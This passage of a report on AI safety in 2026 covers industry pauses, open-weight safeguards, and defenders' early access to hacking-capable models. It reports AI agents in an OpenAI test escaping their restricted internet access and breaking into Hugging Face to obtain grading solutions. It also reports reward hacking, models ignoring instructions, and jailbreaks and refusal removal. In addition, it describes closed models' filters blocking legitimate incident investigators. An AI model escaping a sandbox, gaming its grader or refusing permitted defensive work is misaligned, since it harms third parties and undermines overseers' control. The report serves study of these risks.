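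Agreements to slow or pause AI development depend partly on the companies behind the leading developers. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. According to the institute, however, each proposal would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on identical terms that others could verify. None of the proposals settled what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

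When a joint slowdown needs every company's agreement, each additional company is another that could refuse. If each company independently had an 80% chance of agreeing, four companies would all agree 41% of the time and twelve only 7% of the time. Companies influence one another, so the true odds could be better or worse. Still, a growing group of capable followers could block a joint slowdown without threatening a leader's position.

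Support for slowing down grew in September, when Amodei called for the industry to "pace the frontier". Fudenberg and Koh recount that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon backed the idea, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools.

Anthropic then acted without waiting for an agreement. Amodei announced on 30 November, in the second part of his essay, that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

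Anthropic's six-week training delay counts against the simplest version of the racing argument, in which a company with a close rival never gives up time voluntarily. But the delay had a limited effect because smaller-scale research continued. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Amodei thinks American companies lead Chinese ones by 6–12 months. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that, so Anthropic could delay training for that long without losing the lead.

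Rivals' next moves will provide better evidence. If OpenAI or Google DeepMind also delays a training run, the leading companies may be in Fudenberg and Koh's middle case, where one company's restraint can encourage another's. If they speed up to take advantage, Anthropic will have less reason to delay a run again.

### How concentrated the effort is

Among the companies that build advanced models, safety work appears to be very concentrated. OpenAI reportedly had more than half of the safety staff that Olson counted at four laboratories. Z.ai reported ten or more people, which would add less than 3% to that total if the true number is close to ten. The three companies with the highest index scores are also the three usually named as leaders. But almost all the evidence for this ranking depends on what companies choose to disclose, so a follower that did good safety work privately would look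 much like one that did none.

It is less clear that a few laboratories do most of the world's safety work. Combining Olson's figure for the four companies with the September 2025 tally for everyone outside the large developers suggests that the four employ about 41% of technical safety staff worldwide. Using the tally for the companies too lowers the large developers' share to about 15%. Both estimates are below half, and both are probably too high because the tally omits many academics.

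Measured by money, the leaders' share is probably much larger. Few universities or public institutes could match a safety budget of $250 million for compute alone, and outsiders can't run some experiments without access to a leader's unreleased models. But the $250 million figure is a guess, and nobody has published a comparable one for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or any follower. The ranking of the companies is fairly well supported, but any estimated ratio between their safety budgets could easily be off by a factor of several.

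## Whether safety measures spread along with capability

A follower can manage with a small safety budget if it reuses safety measures that richer developers have already worked out. In the earlier worked example, inheriting safety work cut the total risk from 5.2% a year to 1.3%. But some measures are much easier to inherit than others, and some stop working as soon as a developer publishes a model's weights.

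| Measure | Can another developer copy it? | Does it last once the weights are public? |
|---|---|---|
| Published training methods and tests | Yes, but it has to apply them to its own models | Depends on the method |
| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | Yes | Mostly |
| Refusals trained into the model | Yes | Until someone removes them |
| Filter models supplied with the weights | Yes | Only for users who keep them running |
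| Monitoring, identity checks, account bans, withdrawal | Yes, for a closed service | No |

People with the right skills can remove the refusals from an open-weight model. Casper and colleagues report that there are already thousands of text models modified to disable their safeguards. Most people who want such a model don't need those skills. Tse and colleagues point out that a capable team can do the work once and publish the altered version for anyone to download.

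Mistral came last in the Future of Life Institute's index, but according to The Next Web it has released a small open-weight filter, Shieldstral, that any other developer can use to check text and images against rules written in plain language. A determined attacker won't run a separate filter model, but Tse and colleagues think such filters help to prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated attackers and give other companies something to build on.

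### GLM-5.2 and the wording of requests

In the summer of 2026, two organisations tested GLM-5.2's refusals and got results that seem to conflict. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking or dual-use biology tasks, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. But GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 malicious hacking requests. It still refused most of them when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past refusals.

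| Tester | Request | GLM-5.2's response |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Hacking tasks | No refusals |
| SaferAI | Dual-use biology tasks | No refusals |
| CAISI | 30 single hacking requests with a stated malicious purpose | Refused most |
| CAISI | 10 long tasks that involve building a working attack | No refusals |
| CAISI | Sensitive biology questions | Answered more often than American models, less often than other Chinese ones |

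The wording probably explains the difference. CAISI gave each of its 30 short requests a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose, because so much hacking work also has legitimate uses. The ten long tasks were not framed as openly malicious, and GLM-5.2 never refused to continue in up to 300 turns on each. It seems to have learned to recognise requests with a stated criminal purpose better than dangerous tasks without one.

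SaferAI's tasks were probably more like CAISI's ten long ones. A professional attacker has no reason to reveal criminal intent, so results on tasks like these better indicate how much help a professional would get. The 30 short requests are more relevant to an impulsive amateur who types exactly what they want.

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai's service may apply. It tested the American models with the filters that ordinary customers face. This comparison fairly represents an attacker's options, but it doesn't show how much worse Z.ai is at training refusals, because filters also protected the American models. CAISI also left GLM-5.2's refusals in place and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. In biology, it measured how often and in how much detail the models answered, but not whether the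 answers were correct.

GLM-5.2 did better against agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that an AI agent will read. CAISI tried the best of 31 publicly available attacks, and none succeeded. When an automated system kept refining its attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models CAISI tested, though not as long as the closed American models.

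The victim of a hijacked agent is usually the person using it, so a business will pay for an agent that resists hijacking and has no reason to remove that resistance. Few customers will pay for a model that refuses their own requests. This may be why GLM-5.2 is better at resisting hijacking than at refusing harmful requests, although one model is weak evidence for a general rule.

### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

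Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. It was more careful with GLM-5.3, which it announced on 14 August. According to Baptista and Chen of Reuters, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights by two weeks for testing with selected security partners, added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, trained the model to reject malicious tasks, and planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users.

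Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying an open release. Concordia AI later wrote a safety framework with Z.ai, so Wagner isn't an entirely detached observer.

Most of these precautions depend on Z.ai's own service, and only the training to reject malicious tasks comes with the downloaded model. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it couldn't control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 after release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts these temporary limits with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register to use the models that are best at hacking.

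The training didn't hold up well. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. They never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor that has presumably had the chance to protect Claude against attacks its staff know about, so the comparison may make Claude look somewhat better than it is. The figures for GLM-5.3 are still high enough to suggest that two weeks of extra work left it with little lasting protection against misuse.

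Z.ai had also made the problem harder for itself by training GLM-5.3 in controlled environments to find software flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model's ability to turn those flaws into working attacks then grew more than the company intended.

Besides the concerns about misuse, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests by Irregular, AsiaOne reports. Z.ai has strong commercial reasons to correct this, and it had already tried to prevent a related fault, reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes to earn its training rewards without doing the task properly. So some work on misaligned behaviour does reach followers, although the problem remains unsolved for them, as it was for OpenAI when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

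### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

On 24 October, Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). This approach doesn't depend on the model refusing requests. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more computing power spent on the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task.

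*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws as Moonshot increased its later training. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general data used midway through training and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both for the open-weight release and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot then compared the released model with a version that had kept the security data. Its in-house test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's usual defences switched on. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and succeeds if it runs code of its choice on the target. Within three attempts, the version with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81.0%.

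The released model therefore fails twice as often, on 19% of tasks instead of 9.5%. But more attempts can make up much of that difference. If all the tasks were equally hard and each attempt were independent, the version with the security data would succeed on 54% of single attempts and the released one on 43%. The released model would reach 89% after four attempts and 94% after five, so an attacker could make up for the missing data with one or two extra tries. Real tasks vary, and the released model may never succeed on some of them, in which case removing the data achieved more than this calculation suggests.

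As Maier points out, the released model is still considerably better at this than Kimi K3. The measure slowed the growth of hacking ability between releases but did not reverse it. The comparison also doesn't cover what someone could achieve by training Moonshot's released model further on security data.

Moonshot says it doesn't want open weights to raise the upper limit of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Outsiders can't check this claim because it rests on a private test. This is also another baseline that moves as closed models improve, and the comparison leaves out the filters and monitoring around those models.

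Moonshot gave outsiders a comparison of the same model with and without a safety measure, which they rarely get. The measure doesn't seem to have reduced coding performance much. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%, though Moonshot would have to publish coding scores for both versions to show the effect directly.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

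Before K3.1 Pro appeared, Casper and colleagues had listed as an open question whether removing data could limit dangerous abilities that are closely tied to useful ones. Their example was hacking, where attack and defence draw on much the same knowledge. Moonshot's result suggests that removing data late in training has a real but small effect on hacking ability. The security data accounted for less than 10 percentage points of a 90.5% success rate, and general coding skill presumably accounts for much of the rest.

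Filtering works better for biology. The main evidence is *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues. They filtered the training documents in several stages to remove material relevant to biological weapons, then trained models on what was left. They assumed that a model can't easily acquire this knowledge later if it didn't learn it in training.

Models trained on filtered data resist later retraining better than unfiltered ones and do as well on unrelated tasks, according to Tse and colleagues. The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, which even a follower such as Z.ai can afford. Z.ai spent $183 million on computing for research and development in the first half of 2025, so at that rate filtering would have cost it less than $2 million even if all the money had gone into a single training run.

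The larger cost may be in lost data, because the filter also removed many harmless documents. And filtering has several known limits:

- A filtered model can still make use of dangerous information that someone gives it in a document or that it finds through a search tool.
- It works well when a developer removes material on a whole field of science or engineering, but less well for narrow scientific topics or for general tendencies such as toxic language.
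- Text from the internet comes in a great many languages, which makes dangerous material hard to find reliably.
- A developer may discover that a filter has failed only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again.

Casper and colleagues also don't know whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filtering. A model might work out something dangerous from documents that are each harmless on their own.

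Data filtering can fail. Casper and colleagues cite a finding by OpenAI researchers that the filtering applied to gpt-oss, the company's open-weight models of August 2025, had not been effective. The details of how a developer filters seem to matter a great deal, but developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computing power they used, so it is hard to say why one filter works and another doesn't.

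Timing also makes filtering harder for followers. Filtering has the most effect during the first and largest stage of training, when a model acquires most of its knowledge, and a new release may reuse a base model that has already been through that stage. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on Kimi K3. A developer that decides today to filter its data thoroughly has to wait until it trains a new base model, and meanwhile anyone can keep using the old weights.

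### Testing the worst version of a model

A developer can also try to estimate before release how dangerous an attacker could make its model. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, as described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). OpenAI adapted the model for biological and hacking misuse, then compared the result with other open and closed models to estimate how much risk a release would add.

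*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a biology test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate of human experts' score. But open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot scored about as well as gpt-oss, which limited how much biological capability its release could add. OpenAI concluded that the release might add some, and released the model.

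This kind of test measures something more useful than CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, which left the model's refusals in place. Tse and colleagues explain that ordinary testing gives only a lower limit on the harm a model can do. Modifying the model first gives a better estimate of the upper limit. Every follower can use the published method, but each has to repeat the work for its own models, and again after any major change to the training. That takes skilled staff and computing power, and the developer has to create a dangerous version of the model and keep it secure.

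A reassuring result isn't conclusive either, because an attacker might find a modification that the developer missed. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." Anthropic, a leading developer, said in February 2026 that even after extensive testing it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. A follower with a smaller testing team is unlikely to be more certain about its own models.

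### What remains unsolved

A developer that relies on filtering has to train two models if it wants to sell one with full biological knowledge to approved laboratories and publish another without it. Modular training, which Anthropic and the company AE Studio have worked on, could avoid the second training run. The developer trains one model so that a chosen ability ends up in a separate part, then leaves that part out of the public release. As a hypothetical example, if a training run costs $100 million, a filtered and an unfiltered model would together cost about $200 million, while a modular one might cost little more than $100 million. Tse and colleagues say researchers have demonstrated modular training only at small scale.

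Modular training would also have to keep the dangerous ability from developing in the rest of the model. That may be possible for specialised knowledge about pathogens, but the K3.1 Pro result suggests it would be much harder for hacking, because a model that is very good at ordinary programming can do a lot of hacking without special training.

Other researchers try to make safeguards harder to remove from a finished model, or to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. According to Tse and colleagues, unlearning has tended to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and people have often been able to undo both kinds of protection easily. They also describe early ideas for encrypting a model's parameters so that it runs only with the developer's authorisation, but nobody has yet shown that this works on a model near the frontier.

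Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems, which range from choosing training data to tracing modified models after release. In their view, people can undo any model's safeguards with enough data and further training, so the realistic aim is to make this as laborious as possible. Tse and colleagues add that larger models gain more dangerous ability when their safeguards are removed. Weak safeguards will therefore matter more as followers build larger models.

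### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which applies much of this research to the decision to release a model. Five of its contributors work at Concordia AI and three at Z.ai. The framework covers only open-weight models that approach or match the best closed ones in dangerous abilities.

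Tse and colleagues ask developers to start before training, by selecting the data carefully and estimating how dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. Before release, developers should modify the model as an attacker might, give auditors full access to it and compare it with what is already available. They should then put the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Remaining risk | What the developer should do |
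|---|---|---|
| Green | Acceptable, even if someone modifies the model maliciously | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further precautions | Release in stages, limit access to approved users, or offer a hosted service while deciding about the weights |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend the release |

The condition for the green zone is demanding. A developer can't count refusals as protection if people can easily remove them, so it must be willing to publish the model even if it had none. If Z.ai had applied this rule to GLM-5.3, spending two weeks improving the refusals would have made little difference to the decision. Tse and colleagues nevertheless present GLM-5.3 as a practical example of choosing how to release a model.

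The boundaries between the zones leave a lot to the developer's judgement. Tse and colleagues say the developer should consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after modification, and how well society could withstand the harm. They provide no formula for combining these factors.

They also recommend the most intensive testing and outside audits for open-weight models that surpass the best closed ones, and much lighter checks for models well below that level. This baseline, too, moves as the best closed models improve. Tse and colleagues partly address this weakness by asking developers to review periodically whether many small increases in risk have added up.

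Their list of risks leaves out loss of control, although the red lines they adopt from an earlier Concordia AI framework include it. They say there is no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights makes loss of control more likely than releasing a closed model. But they also report that ordinary customisation, with no bad intent, can damage a model's safety training. If this damage can make a model less obedient as well as less likely to refuse, open release could increase the risk of losing control once models are capable enough.

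The framework consists of recommendations, with no deadlines, no penalty for ignoring them and no commitment by Z.ai to follow them. Separately, Tse and colleagues note, EU rules already require developers of the riskiest openly licensed models to evaluate them, test them against attacks and report serious incidents. Z.ai's main incentive to follow the framework is reputational, because its own staff helped to write down what a responsible release involves. Outsiders can check whether Z.ai publishes a worst-case test with GLM-5.5 and explains which zone it chose.

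### How late the measures arrive, and who pays for them

Followers have now adopted or endorsed several practices that leaders or outside researchers used first. The dates suggest how long this takes.

| Practice | Early example | Follower's version | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving selected defenders access first | Anthropic's Mythos, April 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 4 months |
| Removing dangerous training data | *Deep Ignorance*, August 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | 14 months |
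| Testing the worst version an attacker could make | OpenAI's gpt-oss, August 2025 | A recommendation from Concordia AI and Z.ai, November 2026 | 15 months |

Followers match the leaders' hacking ability in about four to seven months, so two of these three measures took at least twice as long to spread as capability does. Three cases are too few to establish a typical delay, and Moonshot may have thought of removing security data on its own. The followers' versions are also weaker. Anthropic still restricts Mythos, while Z.ai restricted GLM-5.3 for about two weeks. Moonshot's data removal left most of the hacking ability in place, and the worst-case test is so far only a recommendation.

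The two-week delay spread fastest and was also the easiest measure to adopt. It requires no new research, and Z.ai could present it as a service to defenders. Baptista and Chen note that Z.ai's announcement echoed the language of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving defenders early access to Mythos. Followers generally gain less from safeguards against misuse than from making models resist hijacking or obey instructions, which customers want. In terms of the worked example, followers' risk is therefore likely to be closer to the leaders' for accidents and misaligned behaviour than for misuse.

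Others pay for much of the safety work on followers' models. *Deep Ignorance* had co-authors from AISI, a public body, and any developer can use its results for free. Governments, non-profits and competitors also do much of the testing. CAISI's reports on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 came too late to affect those models' releases. The first is dated 8 July, 22 days after the release, and the second came out on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights were due.

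Publishing weights also relieves a developer of safety work that closed developers must keep doing. When the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two companies could at least fix their services. An open-weight developer doesn't have to maintain the copies that other people run. Tse and colleagues expect identity checks and monitoring to move to the sites that distribute models and the businesses that use them. A hospital that installs an open-weight model would then have to choose its own filters, check for misuse and watch for corrected versions, while knowing far less about the model than the company that trained it.

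## Whether defenders can use the leaders' head start

The leaders' safeguards reach followers late and in weaker forms, so a lot depends on what defenders do before the followers catch up. Software provided a real-world test of this in 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which can also build complete attacks without human help, became available for download at the end of August. Defenders with access to Mythos therefore had a head start of a little under five months. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues acknowledged that models with similar abilities "have now arrived".

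### Who gets early access

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme, began with about 50 organisations. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six reasons Claude Mythos is an inflection point for AI* names Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase among them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more on 2 June, from over 15 countries and industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimates that for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people, so the programme helps protect many organisations that aren't in it. But Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the best tools, at least a thousand times as many as the roughly 200 organisations it had admitted.

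In the same announcement, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. The weights of GLM-5.3 were public in less than three months, so anyone who had planned for six months had less than half the time they expected.

Governments can shorten the head start too. In June, the US government had Anthropic withdraw its newest models after a dispute over a jailbreak. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that the withdrawal lasted about two weeks, and that the government then allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for only about 100 vetted American organisations.

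OpenAI's counterpart, Daybreak, has had two levels since August, according to the company's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue, meant for most defenders, provides GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that block security work for ordinary customers. Daybreak Red provides GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained specifically to find flaws and test whether an attacker could use them. Both individuals and organisations can apply. OpenAI checks their identity, makes them attest that their work is authorised and monitors their use. Since September, it has also required individual users to log in with a physical security key.

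The two levels differ greatly in what they allow. In OpenAI's test of advanced and potentially dangerous requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% for ordinary customers and 2% under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. Small organisations can also benefit without joining. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, security companies such as CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks may build the models into products they sell.

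### What the programmes found and repaired

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Glasswing's partners found over 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, and that several partners were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, of which 400 were serious.

Some partners also repaired flaws quickly. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Other companies repaired over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that any customer could use. Anthropic says this was fast largely because the companies were fixing their own code.

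Progress was much slower in open-source software, where the people who write the fixes are often volunteers. Anthropic has searched this code itself, and Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count. These were the figures on 2 November, almost seven months after the launch:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
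| The firms confirmed it as real | 6,009 |
| The project's maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| The maintainers replied | 3,635 |
| The maintainers released a fix | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because some of the 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent without an outside check are false alarms, and Anthropic may have missed fixes that maintainers didn't announce. Many of the reports were also recent.

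The pace of repair is still discouraging. Anthropic had counted 421 fixes around the start of September, so maintainers added roughly 100 a month over the next two months. At that rate, fixing the flaws in the other 4,458 reports would take almost four years, and new reports keep arriving. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw takes two weeks to fix on average, but maintainers had by then fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported. That average can include only finished repairs, so it leaves out the slowest ones.

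Maintainers' time seems to be the main constraint. Several told Anthropic that they were badly overstretched, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. The software industry usually gives maintainers 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it. A repair could therefore take three of the five months and still be on time, leaving users less than two months to install it.

Brockman hopes defenders will be able to use ten times as much computing power as attackers (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that defenders outnumber attackers and have far more chips (Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*). These advantages are real, but using more computing power to find flaws only adds to the backlog if nobody has time to review the results. AI would help more if it also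 wrote and tested the repairs, as it already does for many Glasswing partners.

Outsiders doubt some of Anthropic's figures. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) points out that when Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes, its detailed ledger showed only 202. In one comparison, Claude rated 91.5% of the findings as serious, while the software's maintainers rated 51.3% of them as serious. In 18 cases, maintainers had fixed the flaw before Anthropic told them about it. Garrity works for a company that sells information about software flaws, but these comparisons come from Anthropic's own records. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objects that Anthropic withholds too much detail for anyone to check its claims. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unrepaired flaws, and it publishes a digital fingerprint of each reported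 finding so that outsiders can check the details later.

OpenAI has published less about repairs. By August, GPT-5.6-Cyber had found over 400 serious flaws in one widely used operating system and several in a phone system and a database. In its announcement, OpenAI described one repair, to Google's Chrome browser, and said that work on the other systems was continuing. In November, OpenAI reported that a newer model, GPT-6 Cyber, had found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox. OpenAI sent Mozilla suggested fixes, and Mozilla began distributing updates, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

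Those 81 flaws show that one thorough search doesn't find everything, even in a browser that Mythos had already examined. Each new leading model can find flaws the last one missed, and a follower's model will probably be able to find them some months later. Mozilla can keep up because it repairs each batch before then. A project with two volunteers may still be fixing the first batch when the third one arrives.

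The extra work also falls on the people who install updates. Epoch AI (2026) counted the serious flaws that 21 large software organisations disclosed each month. The highest monthly total before Mythos was about 490, and the total for July was about 2,500. Some of that increase may come from greater interest in looking for flaws, but whatever the cause, the people who maintain a hospital's computers have more updates to install.

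### When a published fix helps attackers

Attackers can also learn where a flaw is from its fix. Open-source projects often publish a fix in their code before they send users the update, and a skilled attacker can work backwards from the fix to the flaw. This used to take time. According to Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the fix that would have stopped it. In a 2020 analysis, the security company Mandiant found that attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws.

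*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports Epoch AI's October 2026 test of whether an open-weight model could do this quickly. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out, and up to 48 hours to build a working attack. The model succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Its attacks could have stolen files from the computer of anyone who visited a web page it had built. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

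The full research cost over $100,000, including building a realistic test environment, so a first-time attacker might spend considerably more than $1,000. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, and they expect the fix to make similar attacks harder. They spent about as much on attacking Chrome and failed, though they don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe. None of the companies that hosted GLM-5.3 for them, including Z.ai, blocked the work.

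Firefox had benefited more from early access than almost any other software. The study therefore shows that finding and fixing old flaws during the head start isn't enough once attackers can turn new fixes into exploits within two days. How quickly users install fixes also matters.

Suppose that an attacker needs *e* days to turn a published fix into an attack, and that updates go out every *T* days. If fixes appear at random times between updates, users are exposed before the next update for an average of

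(*T* − *e*)² / (2*T*) days,

or not at all if *e* is longer than *T*. This gives the following averages:

| Updates | Attack takes 30 days | Attack takes 2 days | Attack takes 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every four weeks | 0 | 12.1 days | 13.5 days |
| Every week | 0 | 1.8 days | 3 days |
| Every day | 0 | 0 | 3 hours |

When attacks took a month, even a slow update schedule was safe by this measure. Firefox and Chrome now update weekly, and Ament and colleagues think this may still be too slow. They recommend keeping each fix private until it is ready to ship and getting it to users faster. Secrecy will probably help less over time, because AI is getting better at reading compiled programs whose source code isn't public. Anthropic has shown Mythos finding fixes in Windows this way.

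The table leaves out people who delay installing updates and so remain exposed. A fix can even increase the danger to them, because it shows attackers a flaw that still exists on these users' computers. Organisations that update automatically benefit from every flaw that Glasswing finds, but those that update once a year may be worse off until they install the fix. Users who installed a fix in June were safe from this kind of attack before GLM-5.3 came out, but most of the fixes for Anthropic's backlog will appear when anyone can use a model like GLM-5.3 to study them.

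### The break-in at Hugging Face

A leading developer's own models carried out the most prominent AI-driven attack of 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could turn known software flaws into working attacks. It had reduced the models' refusals to measure their full ability, and had limited their internet access to a service for installing software. The models' agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service and reached the open internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and broke into its systems using stolen passwords and more unknown flaws.

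Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, collects both companies' statements. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible and had been trying to get the test's solutions. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, write that hundreds of agents took part and were trying to find out how OpenAI was grading them.

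When Hugging Face began to investigate, it asked closed commercial models to analyse records of the attack. The models' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and used it to work out what had happened.

The incident counts against the idea that danger comes mainly from developers who do little about safety. OpenAI ranked second of nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's summer safety index, yet it lost control of models it hadn't released. A head start doesn't help defenders against this kind of failure, because the most capable models caused the harm before outside defenders knew what those models could do.

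The incident also supports the view that open release can improve safety. *When guardrails go wrong*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, calls it a clear example of open models making defence easier. GLM-5.2 was useful on the day, but the problem was the closed models' filters, which a developer can remove for defenders it trusts. Daybreak Blue has offered this for investigating attacks since August. But an organisation would have to get approval before it was attacked, and many won't think to apply. Until vetted access is much more common, a downloaded model will be a useful backup for defenders.

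### Harm from open and closed models

Besides the Hugging Face incident, Kapoor and Narayanan describe an attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic has reported that its own models compromised outside systems several times during tests, though without using complex flaws. Criminals also use closed models. Lawfare describes a hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in partly automated attacks on at least 14 companies.

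Fewer serious hacks have been publicly linked to open-weight models. In August, Axios reported that researchers at the company Dream had found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. But "agent" can mean the software that directs a model, so the model itself may not have had open weights. According to Interconnects, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its release. The clearest harm from open models has been fake sexual images of real people, which Kapoor and colleagues singled out in 2024.

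Criminals are interested in GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that within days of the model's release in June, users of Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get past its refusals. But a security consultant told Axios that much of the AI-made attack software circulating at the time wasn't very good, and that few criminals had the skill to use AI on a large scale.

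Harm from closed models is much easier to discover than harm from downloaded ones, so the known cases do not establish that closed models have done more damage. OpenAI can search its records, recognise its own agents and ban a criminal's account. If someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, no company sees what they do with it. Hugging Face could not tell which model had attacked it until OpenAI came forward. If the attacker had been a criminal with a modified copy of GLM-5.2, the public might still not know which model was used. The hacker who attacked 14 companies became known only because researchers obtained a copy of the hacker's working files.

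This effect could be large. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that there are 100 serious attacks in a year, half with closed models and half with open ones, and that investigators identify the model in 60% of the closed cases and 5% of the open ones. The public record would then show 30 attacks with closed models and two or three with open ones.

Given this difference in visibility, the shortage of open-weight cases is weak evidence that open models are safe, though it isn't evidence that they are dangerous. Investigators usually look into very large attacks whichever model the attacker used, so a long period without any such attacks would be somewhat reassuring. Interconnects covered little more than a month, which is too short because criminals need time to adopt new tools and victims often need time to notice a break-in.

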